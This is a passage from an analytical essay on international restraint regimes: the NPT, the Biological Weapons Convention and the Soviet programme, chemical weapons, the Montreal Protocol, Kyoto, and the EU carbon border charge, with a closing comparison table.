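There is no sign yet of a race on the old scale. According to SIPRI, military stockpiles grew by 131 warheads in the year to January 2026, with Russia adding 91, China 20, and India and North Korea 10 each. The total including retired warheads still fell by 54, because the United States and Russia were dismantling old ones. But these figures predate the end of the treaty, and Lewis expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

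### One rule for the great powers?

On a more cynical reading, this history has little to do with restraint, because the great powers kept the best weapon for themselves and stopped others from getting it, as we would expect of states competing for power.

The NPT's 2026 review conference provided much evidence for this reading. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. The immediate cause was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused to accept. But *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) also reports that the five recognised nuclear powers, who agreed about little else, worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the draft. When the conference president then proposed a purely procedural text, Russia, China and Iran blocked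 that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Enforcement has been selective too. The United States stopped pressing Israel about its bomb in 1969. It waived its sanctions on Pakistan in the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspections.

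The cynical reading is largely right about the great powers, but it doesn't explain the other parties well. Ireland, which has never had a nuclear programme or a nuclear ally, was the first country to campaign for such a treaty, starting in 1958. Argentina and Brazil voluntarily inspected each other. Most members have stayed in the treaty for more than fifty years while complaining about the five nuclear powers, presumably because they would rather tolerate those powers' privileges than live beside a newly armed neighbour. The treaty can therefore survive a good deal of hypocrisy, but it might not survive if those neighbours began to arm.

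### How much did the others give up?

Whether this counts against the inevitability claim depends on how large an advantage the non-nuclear states gave up. In 1945, the bomb offered the United States a quick and overwhelming advantage, and the country went ahead with it. A country considering the bomb in 1970 had much less to gain. Any enemy worth deterring probably had nuclear weapons already, or an ally that did, so a new bomb would provide some safety but not victory. Having the bomb also did not keep the United States from losing in Vietnam or the Soviet Union from losing in Afghanistan.

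Some countries, though, would have gained substantially from having nuclear weapons. Ukraine had Soviet warheads on its soil when it became independent in 1991. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have used the warheads immediately, but it might have gained control of some of them in time. It gave them all up by 1996 in return for assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014, and on a far larger scale in 2022. No one can know whether a Ukrainian bomb would have prevented the invasions, but many Ukrainians now think giving up the warheads was a mistake.

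American protection has served Japan, Germany and South Korea as a substitute for nuclear weapons for decades, so Barnett et al. are wrong to treat the weapons as having none. But this protection works only because the United States has the bomb. It can keep down the number of nuclear states, but it doesn't show how the world could do without nuclear weapons altogether.

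## The ban on biological weapons and the Soviet breach

Governments have restricted biological weapons, which are used to spread disease, more tightly than nuclear ones. A convention signed in 1972 bans them for every member, without the exception that the NPT makes for five powers. But the convention provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped write it, secretly violated it until the Soviet state dissolved.

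### The American decision of 1969

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the country would give them up without waiting for others to do so. Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, testified to Congress that almost nobody had expected this (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014).

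American trials in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could do great harm, but their military value was doubtful for a country that already had nuclear weapons. Disease takes days to appear, the weather can carry it the wrong way, and nobody could guarantee that it would spread no further than the enemy's army.

Nixon's advisers also feared that American research would teach other countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, argued that a country with a long lead in expensive weapons had every reason to discourage a cheap one. The fear that others would learn from American research was well founded. Leitenberg reports that nearly every line of later Soviet research followed something already visible in the American programme, and that the Pentagon had been extremely careless about what it published.

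Moral revulsion mattered too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and by 1969 many Americans were angry about the army's use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon said that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". It is hard to say how much revulsion would have achieved if the generals had badly wanted the weapons, because Nixon could make a popular gesture while giving up little of military value.

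### What the convention forbids

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone because talks that also covered chemical weapons had stalled. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 and now has 190 members, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

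Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, or pass them to anyone else. The convention forbids any type or quantity of biological agent that has no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than listing forbidden germs. This is sensible, because a laboratory needs dangerous organisms to develop a vaccine, but it means that the same work can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose.

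A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia still has one. So for a great power, both the chance of detection and the penalty in the compliance condition were close to zero. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, writes that the convention is in effect "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

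### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of a weapons programme that dated from 1928. The Ministry of Defence had its own laboratories, but much of the new work went on under civilian cover, in the ministries of health and agriculture and in a supposedly commercial organisation called Biopreparat. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven factories were ready to begin mass production if a war with the United States seemed near. The programme involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas.

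Soviet leaders enlarged their programme just as the Americans closed theirs, perhaps because they thought the Americans were cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American weapons research to Soviet intelligence, and after November 1969 a double agent passed on the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House found out in early 1971 and had the operation stopped by the middle of the year. Leitenberg, who later interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to expand. Still, Soviet intelligence had no inspectors' reports that could have disproved the claim.

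The American and Soviet governments may also have disagreed about how useful biological weapons would be. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a programme built around powerful new discoveries in biotechnology. Soviet leaders hoped to build better weapons than the 1960s ones that Nixon gave up.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. The first report reached the West that October, through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts rechecked satellite pictures from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, as Wampler and Blanton recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001).

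The Soviet government blamed tainted meat and kept investigators out. The story was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the area and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. An American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. The CIA asked Meselson to review the evidence. He doubted the official American account and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the facts supported the Soviet one.

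Russia finally let Meselson's team into the city in 1992 and 1993. Pathologists' slides showed that victims had breathed in the spores. The team then plotted where the victims had lived and worked, and compared the map with wind records. Most had been in a narrow zone running south from the military site, parallel to the wind, and livestock had died further along the same line. The team concluded in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that the spores had escaped from the military site.

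Even that did not quite prove a breach of the convention. Meselson thought the amount released was small enough to have come from defensive research, which the convention allows. American weapons experts laughed at this estimate. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who was surely in a better position to know, said the site had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

### Defectors and denials

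Alibek was one of several scientists who revealed the programme. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain and described the programme. In March 1990 the American and British governments asked the Soviet Union to shut it down, and their leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, mostly in private, apparently to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev denied everything, although Politburo papers show that he knew about the programme.

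Boris Yeltsin, Russia's leader after the Soviet collapse, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In February 1992 he admitted to President George H. W. Bush that the programme existed and had caused the outbreak. When an interviewer asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he said that "nobody asked me about it".

Yeltsin banned the programme by decree but left the officers who had run it in their jobs. That September, after more defections, Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the arrangements until the talks ended in 1996. American and European money achieved more than demands did. It paid to convert many of the civilian sites to peaceful work, and foreigners could see what went on there. But the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, and Leitenberg said that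 nobody could tell whether they had stopped weapons work.

### What could inspectors have found?

Nobody inspected the Soviet sites in the 1970s or 1980s, so the evidence on this is indirect. The nearest thing to a test came in January 1991, when American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. The defector had already told them where to look. They found buildings too large and too well guarded for the work their hosts described, and the hosts kept them out of some rooms. The visitors left convinced that the defector was right, but without proof that would have satisfied a court.

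Iraq also had a biological weapons programme after it had signed the convention but before it ratified it. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors had far wider powers in Iraq than any treaty gives. They still needed four years to get Iraq to admit to the programme, and they succeeded partly by using suppliers' records to show that it had bought much more laboratory material than its hospitals could use.

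Size counts against a cheat. Suppose each visit to a weapons site has only a one in five chance of turning up something that the hosts cannot explain. The chance that ten visits to ten such sites will turn up something at least once is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

With two sites and two visits, the chance of detection is only 36%. For a large programme, the real chance would be lower than 89%, because a government that prepares one site well will probably prepare them all well. Even so, regular inspections would have made 50 sites and 65,000 people very hard to hide. The Soviet Union might have refused to sign a treaty with inspections, or it might have run a much smaller programme, which could probably have escaped detection in a couple of buildings.

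### Chemical weapons: inspectors and their limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, does have inspectors. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's country, though none ever has. The declared stockpiles totalled about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

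No comparable figure exists for biological weapons, and one would mean less because a biological programme can regrow its stocks from a small sample. An army that wants to fight with chemical weapons needs them by the tonne, and once they are gone it must build or reopen a factory to replace them.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which foreign ships took away for destruction, but it had not declared everything. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW found that the Syrian government had used nerve gas again in April 2017, and the OPCW blamed it for a chlorine attack that killed 43 people at Douma a year later. Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation. In 2021 the convention's members suspended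 Syria's voting rights, a penalty unlikely to deter a government fighting for survival.

Inspectors removed most of a large arsenal and established who had used the rest, but they could not impose a penalty. In the Soviet case, there had been neither detection nor a penalty.

### The protocol of 2001

In the 1990s members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would add some legally binding checks on compliance. A complete draft, ready by 2001, would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

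American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and of America's own defensive research. There is something in the first argument. Fluegel explains that the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell which is intended. Imagine 1,000 honest laboratories and 10 that work on weapons, and an inspection that arouses suspicion at 80% of the weapons sites and only 5% of the honest ones. Inspectors would suspect 8 weapons sites and 50 honest laboratories, so the share of their suspicions that were correct would be

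8 ÷ (8 + 50) ≈ 0.14

About six in seven alarms would be false. Inspectors could clear up many of these by going back, but each return visit would take up an honest company's time and might expose some of its secrets.

A weaker part of the American position was its comparison of the protocol with a system that would reliably catch cheats, when the actual alternative was no inspections at all. The worry about secrets may also have been less innocent than it sounded. Weeks later the New York Times reported that American agencies had been running secret defensive projects that tested the limits of the convention, and inspectors would have asked awkward questions about them.

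### Trump's proposal and the talks in 2026

The United States seemed to reverse its position on 23 September 2025, when President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". But the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and no document explained it, as the disarmament blog The Trench points out in *A very thin gruel, indeed*.

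American officials gave more detail at a lunchtime event in Geneva that December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a topic for discussion. The main speaker, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and watch supply chains. He mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his speech, and did not connect it with AI.

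Some of these uses are sensible. Iraq's purchases exposed its biological weapons program, and software could compare trade records with hospital needs much faster than inspectors did in the 1990s. But *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, notes that AI "cannot create a verification regime that the convention has not yet agreed to". It also cannot reveal what happens inside a military laboratory if the government refuses access.

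Meanwhile the members have been negotiating in a working group they set up in 2022. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result. It failed to adopt a report in December 2025. By the end of August 2026, its secretariat counted 93.5% of a new draft as agreed, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

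That figure overstates how close members are to agreement. Members can take back what they have accepted if the whole report fails, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Members still disagree about when a country may refuse to export biological materials and technology, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

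The last five days of talks are due to begin on 7 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The draft agreement would set up another working group to discuss what verification might be possible, but it would not bring inspectors.

### Why most states complied anyway

Biological weapons did not become widespread, although many commentators in the 1970s feared they would. CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. Apart from the Soviet Union and Iraq, the clearest known case is a fairly small programme in apartheid South Africa. According to The Washington Times (2025), the American government also says that North Korea has an offensive programme and that Iran has not given up the intention to have one.

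This record of compliance offers limited reassurance because, without inspections, states count as compliant as long as nobody has found a breach. Without the accident at Sverdlovsk and the defectors, the Soviet Union might still be counted as compliant.

The behaviour of the United States is better evidence. From 1980 it believed that the Soviet Union was cheating, and the Reagan administration said so repeatedly, but it did not resume making biological weapons. According to the argument from competition, when one rival defects, the other must follow. The United States did not have to, because it could deter a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons. Members without nuclear weapons had no such deterrent of their own, but probably few of them saw much use for a weapon that might infect their own troops.

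The Soviet Union gained very little from breaching the ban. Its biological weapons could have reached Europe and China but not the American mainland outside Alaska, and they did nothing to save the Soviet state. They offered nothing like the quick and overwhelming advantage that the inevitability claim describes, so the ban is not a counterexample to that claim. The treaty could hold because G was small for nearly everyone, even though violations had almost no chance of being detected and carried almost no penalty. It might not hold if advances in biotechnology made the weapons more controllable, and so more useful to an army.

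## The Montreal Protocol and the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts industrial chemicals that destroy ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it has no international inspectors. But every country eventually joined, and they have phased out 99.5% of these chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty.

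### What CFCs did

The most important of these chemicals were the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which came into use around 1930 as refrigerants. Earlier refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak could poison a household. CFCs were cheap, did not burn and were almost harmless to breathe. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, make foam and clean electronic circuits.

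CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out what would happen next. In the simplest version, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then loses it to another oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

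ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction releases the chlorine again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Over Antarctica, clouds that form in extreme cold speed up the ozone loss, and a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps the cold air. In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone above their Antarctic base had fallen by about a third. Thinner ozone lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer.

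A CFC molecule does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a country that gave up CFCs would pay the whole cost of switching and share the benefit with everyone else. A firm that stopped making them would lose its customers to other firms. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and a few other countries did the same, but other uses kept growing and world production was rising again by the mid-1980s.

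The United States was probably an exception to this logic. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of over a trillion dollars, even if no other country cut them. The benefit estimate depends heavily on the value placed on lives saved many decades later. Still, it suggests that the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, needed its rivals' promises less than the two mill owners did.

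### The producers change their position

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous, and it began to look for substitutes. It largely gave up the search around 1980, when new US regulation no longer seemed likely. The substitutes it was considering would have cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs were legal. Producers and users of CFCs formed an alliance to oppose further controls.

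In September 1986 the alliance supported an international limit on the growth of CFC production, as did DuPont. The company thought it could have substitutes on sale in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to pay for them. American producers also feared that their own government would restrict them whatever other countries did, and a treaty would at least bind their European competitors. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans had a secret lead in substitutes. In March 1988, after an international panel found that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

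Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, and that the treaty created a market for the new chemicals as it closed the old one. The treaty suited DuPont's business plan, but that plan made sense only because regulation was coming. DuPont had dropped the same research a few years earlier, when there was no prospect of regulation. Drago hopes for something similar with AI, a substitute that exists because people decided to restrict the original.

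### What the treaty required

The 1987 text was fairly modest. Richer countries had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of ozone damage grew and substitutes improved, governments tightened the schedule. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

Each member must limit both its production and its consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. If the treaty had limited only production, a member could have closed its factories and bought CFCs from a non-member. Barrett argues that limiting both reduces leakage, which makes joining less risky.

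Developing countries that used very little of the chemicals got an extra ten years to make each cut. This was not enough for China and India, which wanted cheap refrigerators for their large populations and had done little to cause the problem. They joined only after the 1990 meeting set up a fund through which richer countries would pay the cost of switching to substitutes. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. In November 2026 the members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the next three years, though almost half of that is money left over from earlier periods.

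The treaty also forbids members to trade with non-members in the restricted chemicals, or in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. The negotiators considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards. Experts decided that this was impractical because a customs officer cannot tell whether a factory used CFCs to clean a circuit board.

### When joining pays

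An invented example shows how the trade limits work. Suppose there are ten identical countries. A country that gives up CFCs pays 5 to change over, and every country, itself included, gains 2 from the healthier ozone layer. Under the trade limits, each member also loses 1 for every country outside the treaty, and each outsider loses 1 for every member. This is what one country gets, depending on how many of the other nine have joined:

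| Others that have joined | Stay out, no trade limits | Join, no trade limits | Stay out, trade limits | Join, trade limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −12 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 6 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 18 | 15 | 9 | 15 |

Without trade limits, a country is always better off by 3 if it stays out of the treaty. All ten countries therefore stay out and get 0, when each would have got 15 if all had joined.

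With trade limits, joining alone is an even worse idea, because the first member cuts itself off from nine trading partners. But the balance shifts as others join. If n of the other nine are in, staying out is worth 2n − n, or n. Joining is worth

2(n + 1) − 5 − (9 − n) = 3n − 12

which is greater than n once n is more than 6. From then on every remaining country wants to join, and a country that left a complete treaty would drop from 15 to 9. At that point the penalty costs the members nothing, because nobody is left to suffer it. By 2008, Barrett reports, the threat alone had been enough and members had never had to carry it out.

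The hard part is getting enough countries to join. The Montreal Protocol would take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. A country that ratified early therefore did not risk bearing the costs alone. France had tried the same thing with the eight-hour convention, but its condition required Germany and Britain specifically to ratify, so either could block it.

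A threat also has to be believable. In the example, members lose something by cutting off an outsider, so they might not do it. Barrett argues that the protocol's actual trade limits also prevented leakage, so members had a selfish reason to apply them.

It is difficult to prove that the trade limits, rather than the fund or the science, brought countries in. South Korea is probably the best evidence that they did. It exported refrigerators and cars, had been expanding its own CFC production, and joined in 1992, when the limits were about to hurt its trade. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries that liberalised trade ratified later amendments to the protocol faster. They may have had more trade to lose, but governments that favour trade agreements may also favour treaties in general.

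Governments used trade limits again in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which restricts hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs replaced many CFCs and do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The trade limits apply only once enough countries have joined. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* says that this makes it in every country's interest to ratify, and notes that the amendment won strong bipartisan support in the US Senate.

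### The CFC-11 breach

The protocol required all members to stop making CFCs by 2010, except for a few exempted uses. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked CFC-11, one of the two most common CFCs, but scientists expected these emissions to shrink slowly. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US government's atmospheric research agency, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the emissions had grown instead.

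The method is like working out how fast a tap is running from the water level in a leaky bath. Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and sunlight destroys 2% of it a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the measured total falls by only 45,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released 55,000. If it falls by 30,000 the next year, emissions have risen to about 70,000.

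Montzka's team measured CFC-11 in air samples from remote stations around the world. Its concentration fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, or about a quarter, while the protocol's members were reporting almost no production.

Changes in the winds that carry CFC-11 up to the stratosphere could also have slowed its decline, and the team estimated that they might account for as much as half of the apparent rise in emissions. But two other observations pointed to new emissions. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%, which would be expected if emissions in the north had increased. At a station in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to arrive together with other industrial pollutants.

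Remote stations cannot show which country is responsible. In 2019 Matthew Rigby, a chemist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues used two stations much closer to the source, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Instruments there sample the air many times a day. The readings jump when the wind blows from a polluted area, and a computer model of the weather can trace where the air came from. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, give or take 3,000, which accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Most of eastern China's increase came from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

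The rest may have come from an area without a monitoring station. Rigby's team found no significant increase in any other region they could measure, but they could not measure most of Africa, South America or India.

In 2018, campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-governmental group, spoke to Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted to using CFC-11. They used it because it was cheaper than the legal alternative, an HCFC. The protocol was beginning to phase out HCFCs, which are milder ozone-destroyers, and this made them scarcer. The treaty had therefore raised the gain from cheating, G in the compliance condition, by restricting the substitute.

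China's government denied that the problem was as large as the measurements implied, but it inspected foam companies, closed illegal producers and tightened its rules. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for more than half of the fall.

This was a much milder breach than the Soviet weapons programme. The cheats were businesses evading their own government, which had reasons to stop them once other countries knew. Nobody had to apply a trade penalty. But detection was slow, as the rise began around 2012 and scientists published it six years later. Detection also depended on monitoring stations that the treaty doesn't require anyone to run near the likely culprits.

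At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the protocol's members failed to agree on new monitoring stations in parts of the world that have few, or on measures against illegal trade. The atmosphere still contains more HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that escapes from chemical plants, than countries' reports can explain. The World Meteorological Organization is warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

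### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept to current policies. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-destroying substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

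The ozone hole varies from year to year, so a single year is little evidence of a trend. In 2025 the hole was one of the weakest since 1992. At its worst, the Antarctic was short of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in area since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex and notes that ozone inside the hole was still less depleted than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

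A better reason to worry is that the protocol does not restrict ozone-destroying chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. The negotiators exempted them because they assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that more escapes than that. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to ten years, into the 2070s.

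### Kyoto, a similar treaty with no penalty

Like the Montreal Protocol, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 came out of a United Nations negotiation and set targets and dates. It required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average by 2008–12. Developing countries had no limits. Russia and its neighbours were emitting far less than their limits allowed because their industries had collapsed, and they could sell their unused allowances.

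Months before the Kyoto meeting, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that left out developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Barrett thinks part of the reason was fear of leakage, the movement of production and its emissions to countries without limits. Canada and Japan, now worried about American competition, demanded generous credit for their forests as a condition of ratifying.

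Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol with a target of cutting its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2005 they were 25% above that level. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later without paying anything.

Even if the penalty had stayed, it would hardly have hurt. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in the first period was supposed to cut an extra 130 in the second. But each country had to agree to its own limit for the second period, so it could insist on one loose enough to cancel the penalty. It could also miss the second target and defer the extra cuts again. Barrett contrasts this with a dispute at the World Trade Organization, which lets an injured country impose the punishment itself. When the United States put illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on Florida's citrus fruit, among other things, less than a year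 before a presidential election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones began.

Like Montreal, Kyoto had a threshold for taking effect, but countries that stayed out faced no consequences once it was met. In the ten-country example, only the two columns without trade limits apply to Kyoto.

Barrett is cautious about whether the missing trade penalty would have saved the climate treaty. A small group of companies made CFCs, and replacing them was cheap compared with the benefit of preventing cancers. Carbon dioxide comes from coal, oil and gas throughout the economy, and a coal plant lasts forty or fifty years. A trade penalty severe enough to make countries give these up would also hurt the countries that imposed it, so the threat would be less believable, and it might start a trade war. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade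 Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled an embargo on countries that stay out of a climate treaty. The embargo sometimes held the treaty together, but it could be useless or counterproductive when countries differed in their demand for fuel and the damage they suffered. The earlier example assumed ten identical countries, so it understates the difficulty.

CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and Barrett cites a 2007 study which found that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to.

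### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union makes its heavy industry pay for its carbon dioxide emissions through a market in allowances. This risks leakage, because a steelmaker abroad may pay nothing. For years the EU dealt with this by giving exposed industries many of their allowances free, which also weakened their reason to cut emissions. It is now gradually replacing the free allowances with a charge on imports, the carbon border adjustment mechanism. The charge applies to steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026).

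Suppose the free allowances have gone, the European price is €80 for a tonne of carbon dioxide, and making a tonne of foreign steel releases two tonnes. The importer owes €160. If the steelmaker has already paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer deducts that and owes

2 × (80 − 20) = €120

This kind of charge removes the advantage of making steel where emitting carbon is free. It does not punish a country for staying out of a climate treaty, and a country that sells little to Europe can ignore it. But the deduction gives exporters' governments a reason to tax carbon themselves, since otherwise the EU gets the money. According to *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026), the rules for deductions name Turkey's new emissions trading system.

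The charge took full effect on 1 January 2026, and the first results are mostly administrative. In the first week, customs systems cleared 10,483 declarations, and about 1.66 million tonnes of goods came in under the scheme. More than 12,000 firms had applied for authorisation to import and about 4,100 had received it, according to The Brussels Times' *Tougher EU customs checks as carbon border rules enforce 50-tonne limits*. Certificate sales for 2026 imports begin only on 1 February 2027, so no importer has yet paid for one (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). A consultant at EY said in November that the European and planned British charges were already changing where steel is traded. This is plausible, since firms plan ahead, but it is one adviser's impression. Emissions from European industry fell by 3.3% in 2025, but the charge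 did not yet apply, so it cannot have directly caused the fall.

Importers could still avoid the charge by buying a finished washing machine instead of the steel to make one. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding 180 such products. On 1 December 2026, the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed on 417, starting in 2028, with an "emergency brake" for when prices jump (Silva 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). Barrett warned in 2008 that emissions would be hard to calculate for individual products, because identical products can be made with electricity from very different sources. The EU has avoided part of this difficulty by not counting the electricity used to make steel for now.

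Exemptions may threaten the charge more than arithmetic does. S&P Global's *EU CBAM hits the ground running then trips over fertilizer exemption* (2026) reports that within two weeks of the charge's start, the Commission suggested it might exempt fertilisers, and buyers and sellers stopped trading while they waited to find out.

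## Why some restraints held and others broke

Nearly all eight restraints had exemptions, cheating or both, but most still changed what people did. The table gives short answers to the five questions for each case. Matches and working hours have separate rows because the match treaty succeeded and the hours treaty mostly did not.

| Restraint | Advantage given up | Substitute | Could rivals see a breach? | Who enforced it | How long it lasted, and how it ended |
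|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Japan | Small in peacetime, large after 1853 | Little need for one until 1853 | Sometimes | The shogunate, over its lords | About 250 years, until foreign warships came |
| Atlantic slave trade | Large but slow | Free labour, at a higher cost | Often, but foreign flags protected many ships | Britain, mostly alone | Britain's own ban lasted; ending the foreign trade took sixty years |
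| White phosphorus matches | Almost none after 1898 | An equally good match | Yes, with a chemical test | Each member, at its own border | No collapse, and more countries kept joining |
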